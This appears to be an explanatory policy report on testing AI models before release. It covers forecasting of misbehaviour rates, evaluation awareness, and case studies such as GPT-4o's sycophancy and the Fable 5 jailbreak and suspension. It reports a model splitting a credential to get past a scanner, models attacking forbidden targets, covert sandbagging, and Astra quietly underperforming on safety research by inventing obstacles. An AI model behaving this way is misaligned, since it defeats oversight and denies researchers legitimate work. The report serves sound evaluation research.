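| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

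The simulation's forecast for tool results was excellent, whereas assuming no change would have missed a threefold increase. The simulation also predicted that the rate of invented facts would halve, but the rate rose. Williams and colleagues point out that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which favours the assumption of no change, and that the simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. That is a fair defence of the method, but nobody can identify those 11 categories until after the release, so someone deciding whether to release a model does not know which of the 20 forecasts to trust.

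The team made only some of its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before release. It registered a first set on 6 March 2026 and a revised set on 20 April, after improving the simulation. The model was in use by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the results. The studies of the earlier models were retrospective.

### Calculator hacking and the detection floor

The worst forecast concerned what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum but behaves as though it had searched for something. This first appeared with GPT-5.1. The automated audit later found it in simulated conversations, so OpenAI could have caught it before release had the method existed. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The behaviour was forecast to nearly disappear, but it became three times as common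 as in GPT-5.2.

To find the cause, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The users' messages were then exactly right, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. Most of the large errors remained. Williams and colleagues suspect that their software for generating replies differed from the version that serves customers, and they have since corrected this. They calculate that the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5 with a perfect simulation. This is encouraging, because engineers can fix a faulty simulation more easily than they can predict what users will type. OpenAI's published error rates predate the correction, and the next few releases will show whether it worked.

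Even a perfect simulation cannot reveal behaviours that are absent from the sample. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that rate could occur almost 5,000 times a day. The limit for discovering new kinds of misbehaviour is higher, at about one in 35,000 conversations. This figure assumes that the audit detects anything that happens at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. A behaviour that occurs once in 35,000 conversations would appear about 20 times on average in a sample of that size, and almost never fewer than ten times. The audit found no new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's conversations, but the only evidence that it can detect them is that it found calculator hacking, which was relatively common.

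Models that act through tools are harder to simulate, because each step depends on files and websites that may have changed since the original conversation. Testers also can't safely connect an unreleased model to live systems, because it might cause the damage they are trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a library of past tool responses, and read-only access to the network. When a judge had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%.

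### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators generally cannot see how people use a model. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) of OpenAI therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users had agreed to let their conversations be published in return for free access to two older OpenAI models. The researchers replayed about 100,000 of the conversations through five recent models and compared the results with OpenAI's private records.

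Forecasts based on the old WildChat conversations were more accurate than one might expect. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, they were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data, according to Williams and colleagues. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, which is above chance but not by enough to settle a close decision. The WildChat conversations also brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in use, although they date from well before that model, so old conversations can reveal a new model's peculiar habits.

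WildChat was a much weaker predictor of agentic behaviour, in which a model carries out tasks with tools over many steps. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most related to agentic work, such as promising to continue in the background, as in the other categories. This figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times across eight misalignment categories, six of which are these same agentic ones, so the two numbers must come from different ways of calculating the error. It is still plausible that errors are larger for agentic behaviour, which matters because customers increasingly use models in this way.

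Outsiders usually cannot read a model's full reasoning either. When the graders worked without it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, which is to be expected because a grader who cannot see the model's doubts can hardly tell that it hid them.

### Frequent failures and deliberate misuse

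This research weakens the claim that developers must release a model to learn how it will behave. OpenAI can now forecast how often a failure will occur, usually to within a factor of two or three, if it happens at least once in some tens of thousands of messages, and can check the forecast afterwards. The evidence comes from one company's models and mostly from chat, and some of the forecasts were badly wrong.

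The simulation can miss new opportunities for deliberate misuse because it replays what people asked an older model. A criminal who learned that the older model could not break into a company's network had no reason to keep asking. If the new model can do it, the sample will lack the requests that would reveal this. Williams and colleagues say their results do not show that the method is robust to a sudden increase in what a model can do. None of their 20 categories is specific to biological weapons or computer attacks, though some such requests would presumably fall under violent or non-violent wrongdoing.

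An attacker also chooses his questions. A failure rate of one in ten million messages from ordinary users gives little assurance against him, because he can reword his request until he finds a version that works. For the question about xenophobia, he would have needed about eight million attempts on average with the original wording and about four attempts with the paraphrase. The risk he poses depends on the most dangerous question he can find. Jones and colleagues try to forecast something closer to this, though they assume that he does not learn from his failures.

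To estimate rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which trouble is likely, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. Red-teamers search for questions that make the model fail, but Jones and colleagues note that this can find failures too rare to occur in use and can miss others by searching among the wrong questions. OpenAI says the simulation adds to red-teaming but does not replace it.

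There is a hint that models with more ordinary failures also have more serious ones. Sheahan and Carroll gave 15 models from four companies 10,000 WildChat conversations and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages long artificial scenarios to draw out deception and other serious misconduct. The two methods ranked the models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97. If ordinary failures do predict serious ones, a cheap test of everyday conversation could stand in for a test of serious misconduct. But Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall scores may instead depend mostly on ordinary faults, such as invented facts and poorly judged refusals. They say they don't know which explanation is right.

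### Models that recognise tests

All of these estimates could be wrong if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Replaying real conversations was partly meant to avoid this problem, and for GPT-5.2 it did. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or real use. It labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests. For conventional tests the figure was 98.9% to 100%, largely because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

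Models think about being tested during a test less often than they recognise one when asked, but it still happens regularly. In a set of tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning in 26.8% of cases that it was probably being evaluated, compared with 0.018% in real conversations.

Newer models more often show signs of recognising that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the highest setting, the figure for Astra was 50.6%. Astra rarely misbehaved in Apollo's tests, but Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction, given this awareness and only three days of testing.

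Suppose testers run 10,000 trials and see no misbehaviour. At face value, this limits the failure rate to about 3 in 10,000. But if the model recognised 99% of the trials as tests and behaved well in them regardless of what it would have done if it had not recognised them, only the other 100 trials were informative, and the limit rises to about 3 in 100. This is the worst case, because a model may recognise a test and still behave as it would have anyway. A tester who sees only good behaviour cannot tell whether the model behaved well because it recognised the test.

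Models may get better at recognising replayed conversations as tests. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI simulated its behaviour on 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to earlier models. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original sessions. In the simulation, Astra did something seriously objectionable, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra's advantage was slightly larger when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned a test, so test awareness that appears in the reasoning does not explain the improvement.

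Awareness that leaves no trace in the reasoning is harder to rule out, and written reasoning is becoming less reliable as a guide. OpenAI tested whether its models could shape their reasoning on request, for instance by avoiding certain words. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Astra also tends to write down less of its reasoning. Counts of awareness stated in the reasoning are therefore more likely to be too low than they were a year ago. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found still more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, which was also better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

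A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make a bad result less reliable. The AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered the possibility that everything was simulated, which was true. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, the test overstates the danger. The institute was not ready to draw that conclusion, because other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before attacking real systems.

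### Cheating

A model cheats in a test when it gets the score without doing the task, for example by finding the answer in the testing software. Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is, as happened with METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4. But a tester who counts cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have been able to do the task without cheating.

One example is the long-running model whose failures led OpenAI to pause its internal use in 2026. While working on a problem, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and it tried to retrieve them from the evaluation server. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, so the model split the credential in two, disguised the halves, and reassembled them later. OpenAI notes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own. A tester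 who examined each action separately could have recorded no violation.

OpenAI later built a test for this tendency. The test used the hardest problems in a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, with a second copy of the answer planted in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. At its highest setting, GPT-5.6 Sol seriously tried to attack the forbidden system in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs.

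Astra did far better than Sol, and OpenAI says it built no training exercises to imitate this test, though it does penalise cheating in training generally. But in these runs Astra often reasoned about how its work would be judged, and especially about whether the task was deliberately impossible. A model that suspects it is being tested has a reason to leave the planted systems alone that it would not have on a real network. OpenAI cautions that the result covers two planted systems in unusually hard exercises and does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

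### Deliberate underperformance

Testers of dangerous capabilities face the opposite problem if a model deliberately does worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in evaluations without being detected, the model could do so even when monitors were looking specifically for sandbagging. Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it." The result shows that Astra can sandbag when instructed, but it is little evidence of what the model does unprompted.

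Evidence about unprompted behaviour came in November 2026. OpenAI's researchers had noticed that when Astra helped with safety research, it added needless preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist. They wrote pairs of technically identical coding tasks, describing one as safety research and the other as work on making models more capable. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports that Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the task was described as safety research and 16% when it was described as capabilities work. Sol had shown no such gap. In most of the sessions that first raised suspicion, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to hold back, and OpenAI's monitors flagged nothing.

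IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the study, gives more detail. Excluding the runs in which Astra openly refused narrowed the gap from 6 percentage points to 5, and excluding every run in which its reasoning included even a brief ethical doubt narrowed it to 0.75. The gap was close to zero at the start of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards success at tasks, and then grew. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding its abilities to influence decisions about its release, and considers excessive caution the most likely explanation. Marcus Williams, the first author of the simulation study, said much the same in November, although in September he had been "very worried" that Astra was sabotaging safety work.

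Excessive caution would be a less sinister motive than scheming, but it could have the same effect on a test. Testing whether a model can help make a weapon or disable a monitoring system involves the kind of work that seems to prompt such caution. An open refusal would alert the tester, but if the model quietly makes only half an effort, its low score looks like evidence that it lacks the ability.

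The episode also shows how a competent test can miss such behaviour. The AI Security Institute had tested Astra on safety research inside a simulated AI company and found no sabotage and very few refusals. OpenAI's staff noticed the problem on 20 August, two weeks before the model's release, because their projects kept stalling. One of them had made no progress for days and then advanced quickly after switching to another model. The institute's result may have been correct, since sabotage and half-hearted work are different things, but it did not cover the behaviour that appeared in use.

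Testers who can modify a model can partly address this problem by trying to remove the reluctance and seeing whether the score rises. OpenAI did something similar with Astra when it subtracted the changes that one set of training data had made. Astra then completed more of the safety tasks, and the gap between the two descriptions disappeared. Further experiments did not show that those data alone explained the gap, so the company still could not say what had caused it. If a score stays low after several such attempts, that is better evidence that the model lacks the ability than a low score from the unmodified model, though the testers may have removed the wrong obstacle.

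## What testing found before release and what it missed

OpenAI's staff discovered Astra's half-hearted safety research while using the model rather than through a test. Other well-documented cases vary in what was found, when, and by whom. A legislator would also want to know whether a longer or different test could have found the problem sooner, and answering that takes some argument in each case.

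| Case | What came to light | When | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Capability: finding and exploiting unknown software flaws | Before release | The developer |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, 2025 | Safeguard failures in biology | Testing began before release | UK AISI |
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Safeguard failure: two security flaws | After release | CAISI |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Propensity: flattery | After release | Users |
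| Two older OpenAI models, 2022 and 2023 | Capabilities: step-by-step reasoning and chess | After release | Outside researchers and users |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Safeguard failure: a narrow jailbreak | Two days after release | Amazon's researchers |

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic suspected during training that Claude Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains that the 24-hour review before wider internal use was meant to check that the model would not damage the company's systems. Other tests revealed the model's hacking ability. By 7 April, when Anthropic published the card, it knew that the model could find flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that the software's makers did not know about, and exploit them without human help.

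The tests did not need to be long, because the difference between Mythos Preview and other models was so large. In one of Anthropic's exercises, a model is given known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and must turn one into a working attack. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Mythos Preview succeeded in 70.8% of trials and Opus 4.8, a later model on general sale, in 8.8%. At those rates, ten trials of each model would usually be enough to tell them apart. The exercise leaves out some of the browser's defences, so the percentages don't measure how often real attacks would succeed.

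Mythos Preview went to the partners in Project Glasswing instead of the public. The partners use it to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers do. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the project began with 12 American technology and financial firms, including Amazon and Microsoft, and later added about 40 more software companies.

Anthropic says in a footnote that its main safety policy did not require any of this. Under a separate set of rules, it placed Mythos 5, the slightly stronger successor, in the lower of two tiers of cyber risk. The upper tier is for models that can run whole operations on their own and develop new methods of attack. The tests worked, but people at Anthropic chose to act on the result when their written thresholds did not require it. A law that only held the company to those thresholds would probably have let it sell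 Mythos to everyone.

Tests also affected what Anthropic released in June. It gave its Mythos models a task from gene therapy, predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The correct answers came from unpublished experiments, so the models were very unlikely to have learned them in training. Although Anthropic had not trained them for the task, they beat models built specifically for work on proteins. Anthropic concluded that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, so it set Fable 5 to pass most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker Opus 4.8. Earlier models had blocked only a narrow selection of such questions.

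### Flaws that outsiders reported

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began attacking the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in May 2025, before OpenAI had released either. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, published that September, OpenAI said the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, further training of its classifiers (smaller AI systems that detect forbidden requests and answers) and changes in how it enforced its policies. It did not date each change, so some may have come after launch. UK AISI says it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic, some of which opened new routes to a universal jailbreak.

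Outsiders can also improve a test before anyone relies on it. When OpenAI tested how dangerous gpt-oss could be made, comments from outside reviewers led it to change how it retrained the model, according to OpenAI. A weaker attempt at retraining could have produced a score that understated the danger.

CAISI studied ChatGPT Agent before launch but found two serious flaws only when it attacked the released version. By combining them with a method of hijacking the AI agent, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. Because CAISI found the flaws through its own testing, without needing millions of users, a few more weeks of the same work before launch could well have revealed them.

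Fixing what testers report does not make a model secure. According to the UK government, every system UK AISI had tested for its *Frontier AI Trends Report* was still open to some kind of bypass. But the time UK AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models, Computer Weekly reported. It is hard to say how much of that improvement came from outside testing rather than the developers' own work.

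### The flattery of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the model praising bad ideas and agreeing with almost anything they wrote. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. Researchers call this propensity sycophancy. It can do harm when someone asks for health advice or describes a delusion.

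OpenAI's 2 May review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, says the update went through automated tests, safety checks, hands-on trials by experts, and an A/B test. In the A/B test, a small share of users got the new version and OpenAI compared their reactions with everyone else's. The automated scores were good and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some of the experts said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It trusted the scores and A/B results over the experts' impressions, a decision it later described as the wrong call.

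The review also suggested that a new training reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had contributed to the flattery. People often approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping the flattery in check.

A test for sycophancy would very probably have helped, whereas running the same tests for longer would not have. Researchers at Anthropic had published such tests in 2023, including one that checked whether an assistant abandons a correct answer when the user doubts it. OpenAI missed a known failure because nobody had made measuring it a condition of release. Legally required tests would have caught it only if they had covered sycophancy, and a legislator in 2024 thinking about weapons and cyberattacks might well have left it out.

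The case only partly supports the view that developers must learn from use. The A/B test was itself a small release to real users, and its result was misleading because it measured whether people liked what they read. Enough users noticed the flattery and complained only after a wider release. The experts had already sensed something wrong, and OpenAI could have looked into their doubts before releasing the model more widely. OpenAI's tests also missed calculator hacking until the company had a method of looking for unfamiliar behaviour.

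### Skills that users showed first

Outsiders have sometimes been the first to report that a model can do something. In May 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues at the University of Tokyo and Google tested an OpenAI model called text-davinci-002 on arithmetic word problems. It solved 17.7% of the problems in one set when asked in the ordinary way, and 78.7% when the researchers added "Let's think step by step". They had not changed the model, so it already had the ability when OpenAI released it. Other researchers had already achieved similar gains by showing models worked examples, but few people expected a single sentence to help nearly as much.

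In September 2023, users were surprised to find that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a text-completion model OpenAI had just released, played chess well if they gave it the moves so far in the notation used for recording games. Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist in Rennes, had it play against chess programs and estimated its rating at about 1750, the level of a good club player, although it attempted an illegal move in about one game in six. OpenAI's chat models played worse. A tester who had only chatted with the model about chess would have underestimated how well it could play.

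Neither ability was dangerous, and both would have been easy to test for once someone had thought of the right prompt. It is also unclear how much OpenAI already knew. In December 2023, its researchers mentioned that GPT-4's training data included chess games by players rated 1800 or higher, so someone at the company had evidently thought about chess. A developer may know about a skill before users publish it, since developers have little reason to announce every skill they find.

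The two cases are better evidence about elicitation. Testers of dangerous capabilities now put much more effort into elicitation than OpenAI would have put into it for arithmetic in 2022, but they cannot rule out that another simple prompt would produce a jump in performance as large as the one Kojima found.

### Fable 5 before release

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, and a set of classifiers was the main safeguard that kept Mythos 5's hacking ability from Fable 5 users. One component monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and sends anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. Blocked requests usually go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic already knew what the model could do, so the tests before release focused on how hard the classifiers were to bypass.

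| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single hacking questions, then sometimes several steps of an attack |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two narrow jailbreaks, on simpler tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
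| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier method, about five more on another | Exploited a flaw in Firefox; no universal jailbreak |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | No task completed; inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | Completed 5% of tasks |

The automated attacker completed 57% of the same tasks on Opus 4.8 with that model's ordinary safeguards, so Fable's safeguards were much stronger. No tester found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic later said the testing took thousands of hours in total, including work by the US government.

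Some of this evidence was weaker than it sounded. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours. According to the system card, that figure is an estimate, and the hours were spent attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. Participants could not automate their attacks on a large scale or go back a step after the classifier blocked them, as a real attacker might. UK AISI tested the final safeguards, but only for a short time, and was still extending its attack when Anthropic released the model on 9 June.

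The results also gave good reason to expect narrow jailbreaks after release. Two successes in 100,000 attempts is a rate of one in 50,000. At the same rate, a million attempts by the public would produce

1,000,000 / 50,000 = 20 successes.

The true figure could be much higher or lower, because real attackers choose other tasks and copy each other's methods. But with hundreds of millions of users, somebody was almost certain to find a jailbreak. Anthropic had said at launch that preventing even universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch them before anyone used them widely.

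### From release to suspension

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, were testing Fable 5 in the week of its launch. They found they could prompt it to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and the officials sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

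The administration contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the White House, said the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or remove the model, and wrote that "Dario refused," according to the Miami Herald.

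At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it had to cut off everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer whose script queried Fable 5 every minute, recorded the loss of access at 9:59 p.m. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

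The suspension lasted until 1 July. The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the settlement as a fragile truce.

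### Two readings of the Fable 5 case

Officials thought Anthropic had been careless with a model that the company had called too dangerous to give the public in unrestricted form. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness". The source said there would have been no order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. On this view, outsiders did in two days what thousands of hours of testing had not, and the company responded by defending its tests. The fix took less than three weeks, so it was not absurd to ask the company to pause access while making it.

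Anthropic answered that the jailbreak had released nothing dangerous. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic later found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic argued that an industry standard of withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

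Anthropic has the stronger argument about this particular jailbreak. If Haiku 4.5 can write the exploit, an attacker gained nothing by getting it from Fable. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake, and Moussouris got the report from the company. But Anthropic named the models it tested, so a sceptic with the report could repeat the comparison. Officials insisted that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities, but the directive gave no details. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

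Even so, a safeguard failed. Anthropic has since explained that its classifiers should let the model find flaws that other models can find, but stop it from generating exploits automatically. The code in the Amazon report, though trivial, seems to be something the classifiers should have blocked. A jailbreak that gets a harmless exploit past the classifier might also work for a harmful one. Anthropic responds that the technique exposed no ability specific to Mythos. That is reassuring about the examples in the report, but it cannot cover everything someone might have tried with the technique.

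The objection that the government's standard would stop every release is correct if the standard forbids any jailbreak, because UK AISI has bypassed the safeguards of every system it has tested. But an administration official told Axios that the concern was limited to models at or above the level of Mythos, so the standard would have stopped only Anthropic at first, and its rivals once their models reached that level. The government did not hold even Fable 5 to this standard. It lifted the controls after Anthropic blocked one technique, although Anthropic said it expected people to find more.

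The tests before release probably did not miss much. ALICE had already reported that the model blocked borderline requests inconsistently, which is close to what Amazon's researchers exploited. UK AISI's jailbreak was arguably more serious, since it sometimes enabled several steps of a malicious attack, and Anthropic published that result on the day of release. A source close to the company told Axios that the government had received several warnings of the release and had not objected. Red-teamers mostly worked from a list of plainly offensive tasks, such as writing ransomware, and a tester who asked for ordinary code review might have found Amazon's technique before launch. But another narrow jailbreak would probably not have changed Anthropic's decision to release the model.

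The two sides disagreed about how serious a known kind of failure had to be to justify a recall, and they had no agreed scale for measuring severity. Anthropic and its partners have since begun drafting one. Politics may have mattered more than the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a report in The Washington Post that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, partly because Anthropic had expanded the list of organisations with access to Mythos. If so, a better test result might not have prevented the order.

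### Why the public record is selective

Nobody can tell from cases like these how often testing succeeds. When testers find a flaw and the developer fixes it before launch, neither has to tell anyone, whereas users post the flaws they find. Little more than the number is public for the dozens of vulnerabilities UK AISI found. Suppose a group of models has 40 serious problems and testing catches 30 of them, or 75%. If developers publish 5 of those 30, and 8 of the 10 that testing missed become public, an outsider sees 13 problems and concludes that testing caught 5 of them, or 38%.

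The bias can also run in the opposite direction, making testing look more effective than it was. A criminal who finds a working jailbreak will keep quiet about it. If only criminals knew about another 20 problems, testing would have caught 30 of 60, or half. Developers also choose which successes to describe, and Anthropic's account of Mythos was good publicity for both its caution and its model.

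OpenAI's agreements with outside testers require the company's approval for publication and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. The public record may therefore omit the most successful tests. If a tester found something so alarming that OpenAI abandoned the model, the public might never hear of the model or the finding.

A single case, even an atypical one, can refute a general claim. Mythos shows that testing before release can find an important dangerous capability, and the GPT-4o update shows that a model can do well on tests without being ready for release.

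Catching the flattery, arithmetic and chess failures required different tests rather than longer ones, but that may not be true of most failures. CAISI's discovery in ChatGPT Agent, for example, may only have needed more time. It is also easy to name the test that would have caught a failure once somebody has understood it, as happened with these three. To estimate how often each kind of test works, a regulator would need to know what outside evaluators reported before each planned release, including any that never happened, and what the developer did about it.

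## What stands in the way of outside evaluators

Outside evaluators often have about a week to test a model before its release. They usually work at the developer's invitation and access the model through the developer's servers. With more time, CAISI might have found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent before launch. But evaluators also lack things other than time, and a law requiring outside testing would provide only some of them.

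### Time

The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking its work. The main entries are these:

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
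| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least two or three days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
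| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures do not show a steady decline. METR had less time with o1-preview in 2024 than with GPT-5 a year later, and SecureBio's eight days are hard to compare with METR's three weeks because they tested for different things. For many models, developers do not disclose how long testers had. But some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks.

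In one to three weeks, testers can try familiar prompts and public benchmarks and find the obvious weaknesses. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, say that testers with so little time usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. Apollo Research had this difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6. It received a first version on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment and the public got no evidence from it either way about whether the model was deceptive.

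Late results are also harder to act on, because a developer can adjust a filter in a few days but can hardly retrain a model. METR gave preliminary results on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before OpenAI released the model.

The number of days can also overstate how much testing is possible. Axios reports that testers often share one connection to the model, with a cap on how much they can use it. Suppose that a test has 500 tasks, that the testers run each task ten times, and that each run uses 2 million tokens. The whole test uses 10 billion tokens. If the connection allows a million tokens a minute, it takes

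10,000,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 10,000 minutes,

or about seven days without a pause. Three evaluators sharing the connection equally would need three weeks. (The numbers are invented, but the effect is the one testers describe.)

A law could easily set a minimum period. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate in most cases, which is longer than any period in the table. Charnock and colleagues point out that the developer may change the model considerably during those weeks, so the public would get a different version from the one evaluators tested. A short second test of the final version would help, but it would also discourage late improvements, including those to safety. The law would also have to guarantee evaluators enough use of the model, or a developer could comply by giving them four weeks on a slow connection.

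### Access to the model

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it:

| Level | What evaluators can do | What the developer tells them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send requests and read the answers and the full reasoning; use versions without refusal training; switch filters on and off | Subjects covered in and excluded from training, the standing instructions given to the model, how the safeguards work, and brief statements about internal tests |
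| 2 | Train the model further on their own data; see the probability of each word it writes | The methods behind the internal tests, and more about the model's tools and settings |
| 3 | Read and alter the model's internal calculations; examine the filters separately | A breakdown of the training data, and full reports and transcripts of internal tests |

Evaluators get at least 20 business days under the first two levels and more under the third. By that standard, none of the tests in the table of periods clearly reached even level 1, though several evaluators had the kind of model access that level 1 describes. The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers in late 2025, relying partly on the developers' own answers. OpenAI and xAI reported giving outsiders a version without refusal training or filters. Google DeepMind had switched off the filters but did not report removing the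 refusal training. The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

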